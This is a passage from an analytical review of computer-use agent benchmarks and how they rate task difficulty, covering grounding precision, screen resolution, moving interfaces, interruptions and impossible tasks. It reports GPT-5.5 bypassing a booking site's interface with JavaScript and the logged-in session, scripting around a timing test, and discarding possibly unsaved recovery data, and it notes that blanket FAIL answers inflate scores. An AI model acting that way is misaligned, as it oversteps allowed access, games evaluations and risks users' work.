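| | Scope score | 10.7% | 3.9% | 4.2% |

ATMem-UI is the team's own agent. The GPT-5.2 agent solved 6, 2 and 1 tasks in the three sets, and none of the small models solved more than two in any set. Newer models would probably do better, but the design should still be useful for them because the generator can keep adding data.

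DataScope isolates the effect of data better than an application count does because it compares versions of the same template. Three-application tasks differ from one-application tasks in their interfaces and goals too, and they usually have longer routes. V1 and V3 of a template use the same applications and workflow, so an awkward menu affects both equally.

The control isn't perfect, because tasks with more targets also require more operations. According to the paper's list of tasks, the average number of distractors rises from about 4 in V1 to 10 in V2 and 21 in V3, but the average number of required operations also rises, from 2.9 to 4.4 to 6.6. If GPT-5.2 had the same chance of success on every operation, its 18.8% success rate on V1 would fall to about 8% on V2 and 2% on V3. The actual rates were close to that, at 6.2% and 3.1%, so the success rates alone don't show that distractors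 made any difference.

The scope score is better evidence because it gives credit for each correct change, so it wouldn't fall just because a task requires more changes. GPT-5.2's score still fell by about two thirds. The agent must have become less accurate, less complete or both, but the score doesn't separate unwanted changes from missed ones. An agent that runs out of steps partway through a long list would also lose points without confusing two entries.

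Five of the 32 templates come closer to testing distractors alone, because they require the same number of operations in all three sets while their distractors increase from about 5 to 17 on average. Separate results for these five would show how much the distractors matter, although the agent would still have longer lists to read. Three other templates have no distractors at any level, and one of those is the same size in all three sets.

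The available evidence suggests that the failures come more from poor state tracking than from confusion between similar entries. In 40.9% of MAI-UI's failures, the agent kept repeating an action. In one task, it had to text two phone numbers and all starred contacts. It entered the first number correctly, then kept trying to add the second until step 60 and never reached the contacts.

Liu, Chen and colleagues also compared two kinds of memory on a task that involved deleting three expenses from a long list of similar ones. With plain notes, the agent knew which expenses to delete but not which ones it had already deleted, and it searched until it reached the limit of 100 steps. With a list that marked each expense as remaining, finished or skipped, the same agent completed the task in 31 steps. Only the form of the memory changed, so in this single example the original difficulty lay in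 keeping track of progress.

DataScope's control over its data also has a drawback. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of agent memory, notes that synthetic data in benchmarks like DataScope doesn't fully reproduce the variability of real applications. A generated distractor differs from its target in ways the designers chose, while a real inbox may contain forwarded copies, half-finished drafts and messages from two people with the same name.

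## Controls, layout and visual precision

Saving a file takes one click whether the button is a wide one marked "Save" or a tiny unlabeled icon between two similar ones. Both clicks add one to an action count, but an agent is much more likely to miss the icon. The agent has to choose the right control and then give a screen position that falls on it. This second step is called grounding. VisualWebArena rates the visual difficulty of a task on a separate scale.

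### Small, similar and unusual targets

Suppose an agent aims at the center of a target, but its clicks scatter with a standard deviation of 8 pixels both horizontally and vertically. It would hit a square button 40 pixels wide about 98% of the time and a 16-pixel icon about 47% of the time.

Grounding tests measure visual precision directly, because every task is a single click. The model gets a screenshot and an instruction and must give a point inside the right element. ScreenSpot-v2 uses ordinary screens, while ScreenSpot-Pro uses high-resolution professional software with small, crowded controls. *BiGrounder* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B hit 91.8% of the targets on ScreenSpot-v2 and 65.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro. The model in *Seg2Click* (2026) had a wider gap, scoring 94.1% and 55.2%. Icons are the hardest targets, especially in design and programming software.

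Unusual controls are difficult in other ways. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) includes 136 short tasks built around different types of control, with 20 ways of choosing a date and 20 ways of choosing a time, some using analog clock faces. People solved all 40 date and time tasks, taking about 15 seconds per date and 10 seconds per time. Agents sometimes confused similar neighbors, clicking the right day number in the wrong month, or narrowly missed, clicking the white space beside the right date. They also failed on unlabeled icons in less popular applications, where accurate clicking doesn't help if the agent doesn't know what the icon means. The published agent results aren't broken down by type of control, so they can't show whether clock faces are harder than, say, dropdown menus.

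Dense tables combine several of these problems, since a spreadsheet is a grid of small cells that look alike. In OSWorld's 2024 experiments, agents often scored zero on the spreadsheet tasks.

### A rubric for interaction control

MobileGen, which generates training tasks for phone agents, has a written scale for what Kang and colleagues call interaction control difficulty. They define this as how hard it is to map goals to actions across interfaces.

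| Level | The target | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Clearly visible, with a label close to the wording of the instruction; a familiar control such as a standard button | Find and use it directly |
| Medium | Somewhat ambiguous in appearance or meaning | Match synonyms, do limited visual reasoning, or use a more complex control such as a list item, dropdown menu or input field |
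| Hard | Hard to identify, or non-standard or abstract in form, possibly among several very similar candidates; mostly complex controls | Combine context with extensive visual, semantic and interaction reasoning |

The other three measures are the number of steps, the number of distinct applications, and how hard the instruction is to understand. In the dataset MobileGen uses to assess agents, a task is easy if it takes 10–15 steps in one application, medium if it takes 16–25 steps in two, and hard if it takes 26–35 steps in three.

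The rubric covers choosing a control much better than clicking it accurately. It doesn't mention target size or how precise the click must be. The model that generates the tasks needs little precision because it receives a screenshot with numbered boxes around most elements and can click one by giving its number. Dropdown menus and input fields appear at both the medium and hard levels, so the type of control often doesn't determine the rating.

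Kang and colleagues' results on AndroidControl-Curated, a benchmark of phone tasks, suggest that choosing an action and locating its target on the screen are separate skills. The specialized agent GUI-Owl-7B located 83.9% of the targets with step-by-step guidance and 64.5% when it had to plan for itself. GPT-5 chose the right type of action 79% of the time with guidance and 66% without it, but located only 16.1% and 14.5% of the targets. Since guidance barely improved GPT-5's ability to locate targets, its main problem was probably giving the right coordinates.

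### Training on matched difficulty

MobileGen first tests an agent on 500 recorded tasks of varied difficulty. For each of the four measures, it calculates a capability $C$ from the steps the agent gets right and sets a target for the new training tasks:

$$C^* = C(1 + \alpha\eta)$$

Here $\alpha$ controls how far the training goes beyond the agent's current ability, and $\eta$ is a constant for each measure. At the default $\alpha$ of 0.5, the target for interaction control is 1.4 times the agent's current score. For length, the target is four times the number of steps the agent gets right, so an agent that averages five correct steps per task would train on tasks of around 20 steps. MobileGen then samples tasks around these targets, so some are easier and some harder.

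Kang and colleagues trained three models on 500 generated tasks each and tested them on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 phone tasks. They compared the results with those of two earlier data-generation methods, OS-Genesis and GUI-ReWalk, which don't control difficulty explicitly.

| Model | No extra training | OS-Genesis | GUI-ReWalk | MobileGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 25.0% | 31.9% | 33.6% | 40.5% |
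| Qwen3-VL-8B | 31.0% | 37.9% | 41.4% | 45.7% |
| InternVL3-14B | 29.3% | 35.3% | 31.9% | 42.2% |

MobileGen's data worked best for all three models, although its lead over GUI-ReWalk on Qwen3-VL-8B was only five tasks. The team also varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 2 and got the best results at 0.5, which supports the idea that training tasks should be somewhat, but not far, beyond the agent's ability.

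Matching the difficulty accounted for only part of the improvement. Choosing difficulty at random made the results worse, but removing a mechanism that backs out of mistakes during training-data generation hurt them most. Because $\alpha$ changes all four measures together, the experiments can't isolate the effect of the interaction-control rubric or show whether practice on awkward controls helped more than practice on longer tasks.

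### The same tasks at three screen resolutions

Cristescu and colleagues ran their tasks at 1024×768, Full HD (1920×1080) and 4K (3840×2160). The benchmark has a simple tier of 136 short tasks and a complex tier of longer workflows.

| Agent | Simple, 1024×768 | Simple, Full HD | Simple, 4K | Complex, 1024×768 | Complex, Full HD | Complex, 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 89.0% | 73.5% | 37.5% | 11.9% | 11.9% | 4.5% |
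| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 91.2% | 84.6% | 35.3% | 11.9% | 16.4% | 3.0% |
| UiPath agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.6% | 82.4% | 39.0% | 10.5% | 13.4% | 11.9% |
| UiPath agent with GPT-5 mini | 90.4% | 89.0% | 51.5% | 13.4% | 26.9% | 14.9% |
| UiPath agent with GPT-5 | 94.1% | 91.2% | 69.1% | 17.9% | 28.4% | 11.9% |

On the simple tasks, every agent did worse at each higher resolution. Claude Computer Use 4.0 solved 121 tasks at the lowest resolution, 100 at the next and 51 at the highest, although the instructions and required results were the same. A 4K screen has more than ten times as many pixels as a 1024×768 screen, so a button with the same pixel dimensions takes up less than a tenth as much of the image. If a model shrinks a 4K screenshot to 1,024 pixels wide before processing it, a 24-pixel-wide button becomes about 6 pixels wide.

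On the complex tasks, four of the five agents did better at Full HD than at the lowest resolution, and the GPT-5 version of the UiPath agent rose from 17.9% to 28.4%. A larger screen shows more of a table or form at once, which probably reduced scrolling and the amount the agent had to remember. At 4K, the harder clicks seem to have outweighed this advantage.

Grounding alone doesn't explain the differences between agents. The three UiPath versions use the same component to turn intended actions into coordinates and differ only in the model that plans those actions. On the simple tasks, the version with Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 46 points from the lowest resolution to 4K, while the one with GPT-5 lost 25. A better planner may describe the target more clearly or notice a missed click and try again.

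### Moved, shrunken and cluttered windows

In 2024, OSWorld took 28 tasks on which GPT-4V did relatively well, with a success rate of 50.79%, and changed how the windows were arranged at the start. It moved a window, shrank it to its minimum size, or covered the screen with unrelated programs. Success fell by 60% to 80%. Given the starting rate, these must be relative declines, so GPT-4V's success rate fell to roughly 10% to 20%.

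GPT-4V again picked its targets from numbered boxes, so it didn't have to work out pixel positions. The main difficulty was more likely that the controls it needed were hidden or out of their usual place. It could sometimes switch between windows, but it failed to maximize the one it needed, even though doing so would have undone much of the disturbance.

The drop may be exaggerated because the designers picked tasks on which GPT-4V had done well. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so its score might have fallen somewhat on a second attempt even with the windows unchanged.

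### How recent models do

Both experiments used old models, and results for 2026 models on the same variations are hard to find, but models have clearly improved on ordinary OSWorld tasks. No model in the original experiments solved more than 6% of those tasks from screenshots alone. In Yutori's copy of the official results, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 both scored above 80% without an accessibility tree or coding actions, so they located their targets visually.

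Grounding has improved on small controls too. *AutoFocus* (2026) lists GPT-4o as hitting 0.8% of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro and none of the icons. *MHVF* (2026) lists 87.9% for GPT-5.5 with a method that crops the screenshot in stages. But high scores don't always carry over to other tests. The method in *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) reaches 75.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro but 44.7% on UI-Vision, another grounding test.

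Changes to the display still make grounding harder. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) cites research from the same year in which changing the zoom level reduced grounding accuracy. *Continual GUI Agents* (2026) lists the move from 1080p to 4K among the changes that make grounding hard to maintain.

### Does the difficulty belong to the task or to the agent's input?

Cropping a screenshot changes the model's input but not the task. *UI-Zoomer* (2026) found that zooming in on uncertain targets helped least on ScreenSpot-v2 and most on ScreenSpot-Pro, where it raised accuracy by 12.5% on icons and 11.1% on text. Much of the difficulty of small targets therefore comes from how models process large images.

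An accessibility tree, which describes the screen in text, can reduce the need for visual precision because the agent can look up a button's coordinates instead of estimating them. In OSWorld's 2024 experiments, adding the tree to the screenshot raised GPT-4V's success rate from 5.26% to 12.17%, but Gemini Pro 1.5's fell slightly, from 5.40% to 5.10%. The trees were long. OSWorld also suggests that numbered boxes drawn on screenshots may have added clutter on screens with many elements, such as spreadsheet cells.

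Agents that read a page's structure aren't always more robust than agents that work from pixels, since the structure can list a button that something else on the screen is covering. *RealGUINoise* (2026) disturbs interfaces in several ways. Its visual noise reduced the success of Claude Computer Use, which works from screen coordinates, by 6.6%, and that of Browser-Use, which relies heavily on page structure, by 41.4%. The two agents differ in many other ways, so their use of page structure may not explain the whole gap.

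An agent that edits a spreadsheet file with a script doesn't have to find or click any cells on the screen. In the FreeCAD task, however, the agent used scripts and still produced an inaccurate part. More accurate clicking wouldn't have fixed that, because the agent had to get the shape right however it operated the program. That difficulty is part of the task, while the difficulty of clicking a tiny icon depends mostly on the agent's input and tools. A visual difficulty level is therefore hard to interpret unless the benchmark also states the screen resolution, what the agent can see and whether it can run code.

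### Visual-spatial precision in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWORLD 2.0* uses the tag "visual-spatial precision" for tasks that depend on exact location, geometry, placement, timing or alignment. It applies to 45 of the 108 tasks.

| Agent | Partial score, tagged tasks | Partial score, all tasks | Completed, tagged tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.2% | 49.5% | 5 of 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.9% | 49.1% | 6 of 45 |
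| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.5% | 41.5% | 4 of 45 |
| MiniMax M3 | 19.8% | 22.3% | 2 of 45 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 19.8% | 21.5% | 1 of 45 |

Four of the five models scored lower on these tasks than on the whole benchmark, while GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher. GPT-5.5 scored about seven points more than Opus 4.7 but completed one fewer task.

Individual runs give clearer examples of failures caused by poor visual precision. GPT-5.5 reached an interactive puzzle and repeatedly tried to drag the pieces into place but couldn't complete the level. In a video-editing task, Opus 4.7 had to cover every spider in a game clip with solid black. Its video had the right number of frames, but it missed a spider in one of the places the checker sampled and blacked out parts of the background.

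The benchmark's analysis of agent behavior also labels runs in which the agent misread the screen or couldn't use it reliably. This happened in 20.4% of GPT-5.5's runs, 46.3% of Opus 4.7's, 52.8% of Sonnet 4.6's and 61.1% of MiniMax M3's. GPT-5.5 itself assigned the labels, and people then checked them.

GPT-5.5's low rate may reflect less use of the screen rather than better vision. It operated the interface much as a person would in only 29 of the 108 tasks, compared with 87 for Opus 4.7, so it had fewer chances to misread a screen or miss a button. If all the labeled problems occurred in those runs, they affected 22 of GPT-5.5's 29 and 50 of Opus 4.7's 87. The published counts don't show how many of the problems did occur there, so they can't separate the two explanations.

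## Interfaces that change and unexpected events

In most benchmark tasks, nothing on the computer changes unless the agent changes it. An agent can study a screenshot for a minute and the button will still be there. Some tasks don't wait, and others put something in the way that the instruction never mentioned. Benchmarks often call all of this "dynamic", but it covers three different problems:

- Streaming interaction: the picture changes between the screenshot and the action. A button may have moved, although the task is the same.
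- Dynamic environment: the facts of the task change while the agent works. A new message might lower a budget limit, for example, which makes an earlier decision wrong.
- Exception: something blocks the expected path, such as an error dialog, a permission request, a missing record or an impossible request.

A streaming task would become an ordinary one if the screen froze while the agent was thinking. A dynamic task would too if the agent received every message at the start, although the messages could still contradict each other. Neither change would remove the difficulty of an exception, because the agent would still have to decide whether to close the dialog, find another route, ask the user or give up.

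OSWorld 2.0 tags 6 tasks as streaming, 10 as dynamic and 6 as requiring the agent to ask the user about something missing or wrong. At least two tasks have two of these tags, so at most 20 of the 108 tasks have any of them. The groups are so small that one task can change a group's completion rate by 10 to 17 percentage points. The table shows partial scores from *OSWORLD 2.0*, with the number of completed tasks in parentheses.

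| Agent | Streaming (6 tasks) | Dynamic (10 tasks) | Asking the user (6 tasks) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.8% (3) | 46.2% (3) | 43.1% (1) | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.1% (2) | 45.1% (3) | 52.0% (1) | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.7% (0) | 22.0% (1) | 51.9% (1) | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 6.4% (0) | 17.9% (0) | 16.8% (0) | 22.3% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 0% (0) | 16.3% (0) | 22.5% (0) | 21.5% |

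Averaged over the five models, streaming tasks (21.0%) and dynamic tasks (29.5%) have the lowest partial scores of all ten challenge tags.

### A pop-up that moves while the agent thinks

In the hotel-booking task, a promotional pop-up with a countdown timer appears over the search results, and the agent has to close it before opening the hotel's page. The pop-up keeps drifting across the screen. In three consecutive screenshots from one run, it is in the upper right, then the lower left, then the middle right. Each time, the agent correctly locates the close button, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

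If a button is 30 pixels wide and moves sideways at 100 pixels per second, a click aimed at its center will hit only if it arrives within 0.15 seconds of the screenshot. When limited to one action per step, Opus 4.7 wrote an average of about 470 output tokens per step and Opus 4.8 about 1,360. At an assumed 80 tokens per second, a step would take Opus 4.7 about 6 seconds to write and Opus 4.8 about 17.

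An agent that thinks longer can be more likely to miss a moving button, because the button keeps moving away from where the agent saw it. After a few seconds the old position is useless, so further delay probably does little extra harm. *OSWORLD 2.0* claims only that no amount of additional reasoning can make up for the delay.

It also describes some streaming tasks as structurally impossible for agents that work from screenshots. That seems too strong for this task, because Opus 4.7 got past the pop-up and reached the checkout, according to the paper's own audit. The audit doesn't include how it did this.

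GPT-5.5 got a perfect score on the task by bypassing the page's interface. It ran JavaScript to read the website's code and found a hidden address that opens the checkout. It then sent a request for the Deluxe Suite using the browser's logged-in session and opened a checkout link it had written itself. *OSWORLD 2.0* treats this as unsafe behavior, but the task score doesn't reflect that.

In another streaming task, the dinosaur game built into Chrome, GPT-5.5 injected a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys. The audit labels that run "untested" because the agent never had to time its own actions. These two runs appear to be two of GPT-5.5's three completed streaming tasks, so its lead in the table is poor evidence that it handles moving screens better.

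### Messages that override earlier rules

In the purchase-order task, the user is an accountant who has to fill in a form from several teams' requests. The rules, which the manager has posted in a team chat, include budget limits, approved vendors and some exceptions. More messages arrive while the agent is reading the requests. One reverses an earlier decision about a camera for the marketing team. A later one raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved hardware vendor.

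The last message can reverse both approvals and rejections. A $1,500 request that the agent has already rejected may now be allowed, while an $800 order from the old vendor, which was acceptable a few minutes earlier, may not be. The agent has to notice the message, work out which rows it affects, and go back to change them. If it reads the chat only once, the form will be wrong even if every click was accurate.

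*OSWORLD 2.0* describes three runs that went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet's structure intact but missed a late approval for a Salesforce purchase. MiniMax M3 missed the same approval and also changed a row it should have left alone. GPT-5.5 edited the underlying file directly and overwrote that protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it.

Only the missed approval clearly results from the changing facts. An agent could overwrite a protected row just as easily if all the messages had been there from the start. Running the task with and without the delay would show how much difficulty the late messages add. The low partial scores on dynamic tasks can't show this, and completion rates were higher on those tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each completed 3 of the 10 dynamic tasks, about twice their overall rate.

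### Information that disappears between screenshots

The purchase-order messages stay in the chat, so an agent that misses a notification can still find them. Other information is on the screen only briefly. If a message is visible for $d$ seconds and the agent takes a screenshot every $T$ seconds, with $d$ shorter than $T$, the chance that a screenshot catches it is

$$P(\text{seen}) = \frac{d}{T}$$

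An agent that takes ten seconds per step would catch a three-second notification 30% of the time, and one that thinks longer before each step would catch it less often.

In *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) introduce DynamicGUIBench, which tests agents on interfaces that change between screenshots. Its 149 desktop tasks cover ten application categories and run on OSWorld's infrastructure. In one example, a login page briefly shows a cache error with an instruction to click "Refresh". An agent that sees only the screens before and after the message keeps clicking "Login".

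Liu, Pan and colleagues argue that a screenshot taken after each action doesn't contain everything the agent needs to choose the next one. A hidden state $H_t$ lies between the observations $O_t$ and $O_{t+1}$, and what happens in it may not appear in either screenshot. The task is then only partly observable. They say that earlier benchmarks assume each screenshot fully represents the current state.

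Xie and colleagues had already defined OSWorld's tasks as partially observable. An OSWorld agent can't see the contents of a closed file, for example, but it can open the file. DynamicGUIBench adds information that the agent may be unable to get back. Keeping old screenshots helps if one of them captured that information. Otherwise, the agent needs some other record, such as a video of the screen.

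The benchmark has four categories. The table compares the best ordinary agent, Qwen3-VL-8B, with the team's system, DynamicUI, which uses the same model but also receives selected frames from a screen recording. The task counts are inferred from the published percentages.

| Category | Tasks | What the agent has to deal with | Qwen3-VL-8B | DynamicUI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptive UI states | 16 | A warning, security prompt or error that blocks the work | 25.0% | 43.8% |
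| Ephemeral reference | 85 | A recent selection, an earlier step or a last-used setting | 12.3% | 20.0% |
| Dynamic list selection | 22 | A changing list from which it must choose by recency, rank or price | 13.6% | 22.7% |
| Content-triggered interaction | 26 | A cue in a text, image, video or subtitle that tells it to act | 19.2% | 15.4% |
| All tasks | 149 | | 15.1% | 22.1% |

(The paper's text gives slightly different category scores for DynamicUI. They add up to 31 solved tasks instead of 33, which matches the result for a version without one of its components.)

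More than half of the tasks depend on short-lived history, so the overall score mostly measures memory for recent events. Only 16 tasks involve an interrupting dialog.

The results give some support to the argument about hidden states. Qwen3-VL-8B scored about the same with 15 steps as with 50, which suggests it didn't just need more steps. DynamicUI also improved its score by 7.0 points on DynamicGUIBench but by only 2.6 points on OSWorld, where less information disappears.

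But the selected video frames alone raised the score only from 15.1% to 17.4%. Most of the remaining gain came after the team added a second model, GPT-5.4-mini, to review progress and suggest next steps. When Qwen3-VL-8B did this reviewing itself, the whole system scored 11.3%, worse than the plain agent. Liu, Pan and colleagues didn't test the GPT-5.4-mini reviewer without the video frames, so a good part of the improvement may come from a stronger model's advice.

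The other agents in the comparison were also weak by current standards. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 8.7% here and 17.2% on OSWorld. The low scores therefore don't show how hard the tasks would be for a 2026 frontier model.

### Inserting interruptions into ordinary tasks

*GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song et al., 2025) contains 5,318 tasks based on recordings of people's ordinary work on websites and Windows applications. Of these, 200 include one of seven problems: an action that has no effect, a login page, a CAPTCHA, an advertisement, a cookie notice, a slow page or a lost connection. Besides the usual actions, the agent can choose "wait", which suits a slow page, or "human", which means that a person needs to step in. An agent that doesn't have the user's password, for example, needs a person to get past a login page.

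The agents see recorded screenshots instead of operating live software. At each step, the agent predicts an action, and the benchmark shows the next recorded screenshot whether or not that action was right. All five models in the study did substantially worse on the abnormal tasks. But the test can't measure whether a model would have recovered from a wrong action, because a wrong action doesn't change the next screenshot.

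*D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism and instead inserts interruptions into live Android applications. Their benchmark has 152 tasks in eight applications, including Amazon, Google Maps and the Chinese navigation app Amap. The interruptions include low-battery warnings, lost connections, crashes, permission requests and update prompts.

A rule decides when each one appears. In Amap, for instance, the system opens a request for location access when the screen's text description contains at least three of four specific words, which include "Drive" and "Nearby". If the agent accepts, it is taken to the phone's settings, where it has to turn on the permission and find its way back. If it refuses, the application closes, so an agent that dismisses every dialog will make its task harder.

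Chen and colleagues compared performance with and without interruptions, and success rates fell by up to 33% for the two agents they highlight, UI-TARS-72B and AgentCPM-GUI-8B. This comparison is better evidence about exceptions than a low score on a separate set of "abnormal" tasks. But a detour through the settings adds actions, so part of the drop may be due to length. The dialogs also come from a separate app that fills in templates, and an agent might handle real system dialogs differently.

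Liu, Pan and colleagues object that the problems in both benchmarks remain visible on the next screenshot. A permission dialog does remain visible, but that doesn't make it easy to handle, because an agent can see the request and still lose track of its original task in the settings menu.

### Impossible tasks and the credit for giving up

OSWorld includes 30 tasks that no one can complete, 8.1% of the total. They come from real users who asked for features that had been removed or had never existed. The correct answer is the special action FAIL.

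An agent that answered FAIL to every task without looking at the screen would score 8.1%. In 2024, Xie and colleagues tested 26 combinations of models and input types, and 21 of them scored lower than that, including all six that used screenshots alone.

A less crude agent can also benefit by answering FAIL whenever it gets stuck, since it loses no points on a task it was going to fail anyway. Suppose an agent can solve only 5% of the 339 possible tasks, or 17 tasks. If it answers FAIL on everything else, it also gets credit for the 30 impossible tasks and scores 12.7%, slightly more than the 12.24% of the best model in the original experiments.

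A correct FAIL doesn't show that the agent understood why the task was impossible. A benchmark could check this by also reporting how often the agent answers FAIL on possible tasks. A high rate would suggest that the agent gives up when stuck rather than recognizing impossible requests.

Strong agents, by contrast, lose points if they never give up. Even if they complete every feasible task, they can't score more than 91.9% on the full set. The impossible tasks may therefore account for a good part of the remaining errors of an agent trained to keep trying.

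### Asking the user and recovering from errors

When a fact is missing, an agent can sensibly ask the user instead of giving up. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent fills in an application for a visa document. The program costs $18,000, but the bank certificate on file shows only $12,000. The agent should stop and ask the user before submitting the application. A language model plays the user and answers from a fixed set of facts, so the benchmark doesn't need a person to respond.

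Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall, asked for a new certificate, checked it and submitted the application. In a documented run, the agent also questioned the replacement certificate because it had the same account number and dates as the original and was in a hidden folder with a random name. *OSWORLD 2.0* attributes the points Opus 4.7 still lost to a problem in the checker. Weaker agents submitted incomplete applications without asking for a new certificate.

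Only six tasks are tagged for this kind of interaction, but the paper validated its simulated user on 20 tasks that it describes as involving such interaction. Asking the user questions may therefore be possible, or even useful, in more tasks than the six tagged.

Recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of every model's activity in *OSWORLD 2.0*, which divided each run into five-step windows and sorted them into 15 kinds of activity. Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair, while GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 spent close to 3% on each.

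A small share can be fine, since an agent that makes few mistakes has little to repair and a good repair may take only one step. But these agents left many mistakes uncorrected and stopped too early in at least three quarters of their runs. The same paper also found repeated, unproductive attempts at recovery in 56.5% of GPT-5.5's runs and 90.7% of Opus 4.7's. The agents often seem to have noticed that something was wrong without finding out what it was.

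The agent also caused some exceptions itself. In a task that involved putting a 3D logo into a presentation, GPT-5.5 force-quit LibreOffice five times when its scripts had problems. The program then offered to recover the open document. GPT-5.5 clicked "Discard" and confirmed, although the recovery data might have contained unsaved work. It still got a partial score of 75%. This would have counted as a success under a criterion that measures how quickly an agent clears a dialog.

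### Controls the agent has to learn

An interface can also be difficult because the agent doesn't know how it will respond. *Learn from Move* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) argues that benchmarks have relied too heavily on longer workflows to make tasks harder. Agents can often shorten these workflows with code or other tools, so a longer workflow doesn't necessarily test their ability to use a screen. The paper instead proposes short tasks in which the agent must discover how the controls work.

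The benchmark, LatentGUIWorld, has three pairs of tasks. In the ordinary version of Drag, the agent drags a shape into the matching outline, and the shape moves exactly as far as the pointer. In the other version, the pointer stays at the center of the view while the scene moves around it, and the shape moves by

$$\text{shape movement} = g \times \text{commanded movement}$$

The value of $g$ changes from one attempt to the next, and the screen doesn't show it. The agent can find it with a test movement. If a command to move 100 pixels shifts the shape by 60, then $g$ is 0.6. To cover another 240 pixels, the agent has to command a movement of 400.

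In Ten-Choice, the agent has to find a particular message among ten identical-looking objects by pointing at them. The second version again moves the view by an unknown amount. In Rotation, the agent has to turn part of an image until it lines up with the rest, and both versions hide how strongly the image responds and which way it turns. Each version has 150 test cases.

| Agent | Drag, ordinary | Drag, hidden response | Ten-Choice, ordinary | Ten-Choice, hidden response | Rotation, inner ring | Rotation, outer ring |
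|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 2.0% | 100% | 56.0% | 65.3% | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1.3% | 32.7% | 16.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 100% | 6.0% | 100% | 3.3% | 25.3% | 6.0% |
| LatentLearner-9B | 96.0% | 41.3% | 99.3% | 40.7% | 11.3% | 11.3% |

These tasks don't involve streaming, because nothing moves while the agent thinks. The interface is unfamiliar, but $g$ stays the same throughout an attempt. The fall from 100% to 2% isn't due to $g$ alone, because the paired versions also differ in how the view works, and in some Drag cases the target starts off-screen.

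The agents fail partly because they don't experiment unprompted. When Lu and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to explore first and explained how the view worked, its successes rose from 28 to 41 out of 50 on Ten-Choice and from 1 to 11 out of 50 on Drag. Some agents also sent a complete drag as a single action, so they released the mouse button before they could see the drag's effect. Batching actions saves steps when each one's effect is predictable, but here it removes the feedback the agent needs.

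LatentLearner-9B is the team's small model, trained on 24,000 demonstrations of these tasks. After further reinforcement learning, it solved 92.0% of the hidden-response Drag cases and 75.3% of the Ten-Choice cases, using at most 12 turns. Graded by action count, such short tasks would be easy or moderately hard, yet most leading agents fail them. But since a small model can learn two of the three games, much of their difficulty for larger models may come from unfamiliarity. Rotation was harder to learn. The same kind of training raised success to only 27.3% on the inner ring and left it at 11.3% on the outer ring.

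## How benchmarks combine criteria into levels

Online-Mind2Web grades its tasks only by action count, and OSWorld only by human completion time. A benchmark that uses several criteria also needs a rule for combining them into a level, and that rule can matter as much as the criteria. Applied to the ratings from one benchmark, three reasonable rules would label 15%, 34% or 45% of the tasks hard.

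### Averaging an action scale and a visual scale

*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) rates each of its 910 tasks on two scales. The tasks use three self-hosted websites: a classified ads marketplace, an online shop and a Reddit-style forum.

| Rating | Estimated human actions | What the agent has to see |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Up to 3 | Colors, shapes, or whether an object such as a cat is present |
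| Medium | 4–9 | Patterns, meaning, or short text in large print |
| Hard | 10 or more | Several images, fine details, or text that is small or long |

A task's overall level is the average of its two ratings. Koh and colleagues call the action scale "reasoning" when they describe this average, but the scale measures only length. A task with twelve obvious clicks would therefore count as hard reasoning.

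Annotators can depart from the average if a task mainly tests one of the two demands. They often have to use judgment anyway, because the average can fall between two levels and the paper gives no rule for rounding. For example, if easy is 1, medium 2 and hard 3, a task rated medium on one demand and hard on the other averages 2.5.

The published results show how common this is. Koh and colleagues report success rates for three agents on each of the nine combinations of ratings, and the task counts below reproduce all 27 percentages. The success rates below are for GPT-4V, which chose its targets from numbered boxes on the screenshot.

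| Actions | Visually easy | Visually medium | Visually hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 143 tasks, 30.1% | 117 tasks, 20.5% | 38 tasks, 26.3% |
| 4–9 | 125 tasks, 15.2% | 115 tasks, 11.3% | 77 tasks, 11.7% |
| 10 or more | 64 tasks, 14.1% | 96 tasks, 10.4% | 135 tasks, 8.9% |

By these counts, 415 of the 910 tasks (46%) have an average of 1.5 or 2.5, so the rule alone doesn't determine their level.

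The average puts the tasks in a sensible order. GPT-4V's success rate falls from 30.1% at an average of 1 to 17.8% at 1.5, 14.7% at 2, 11.0% at 2.5 and 8.9% at 3. But tasks with the same average can differ a lot in difficulty. Among tasks with an average of 2, GPT-4V solved 26.3% of those that are short but visually hard and 11.3% of those that are medium on both scales.

Equal weights also seem wrong for this agent. GPT-4V solved 21.4% of the visually easy tasks and 12.4% of the visually hard ones, but the visually hard tasks tend to be longer. If both groups had the same mix of lengths as the whole benchmark, the gap would shrink from 9 points to about 4. After the same kind of adjustment for visual difficulty, the gap between the shortest and longest tasks is about 14 points. GPT-4V is an old model, and other agents might need different weights.

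Some tasks are hard for reasons that neither scale measures. In one shopping task, the agent must add the red product in the second row to the cart. The task is easy on both scales, but every agent in the study failed it. GPT-4V clicked a blue tablecloth in the first row and gave up when it couldn't order the tablecloth in red.

### Requiring every condition at once

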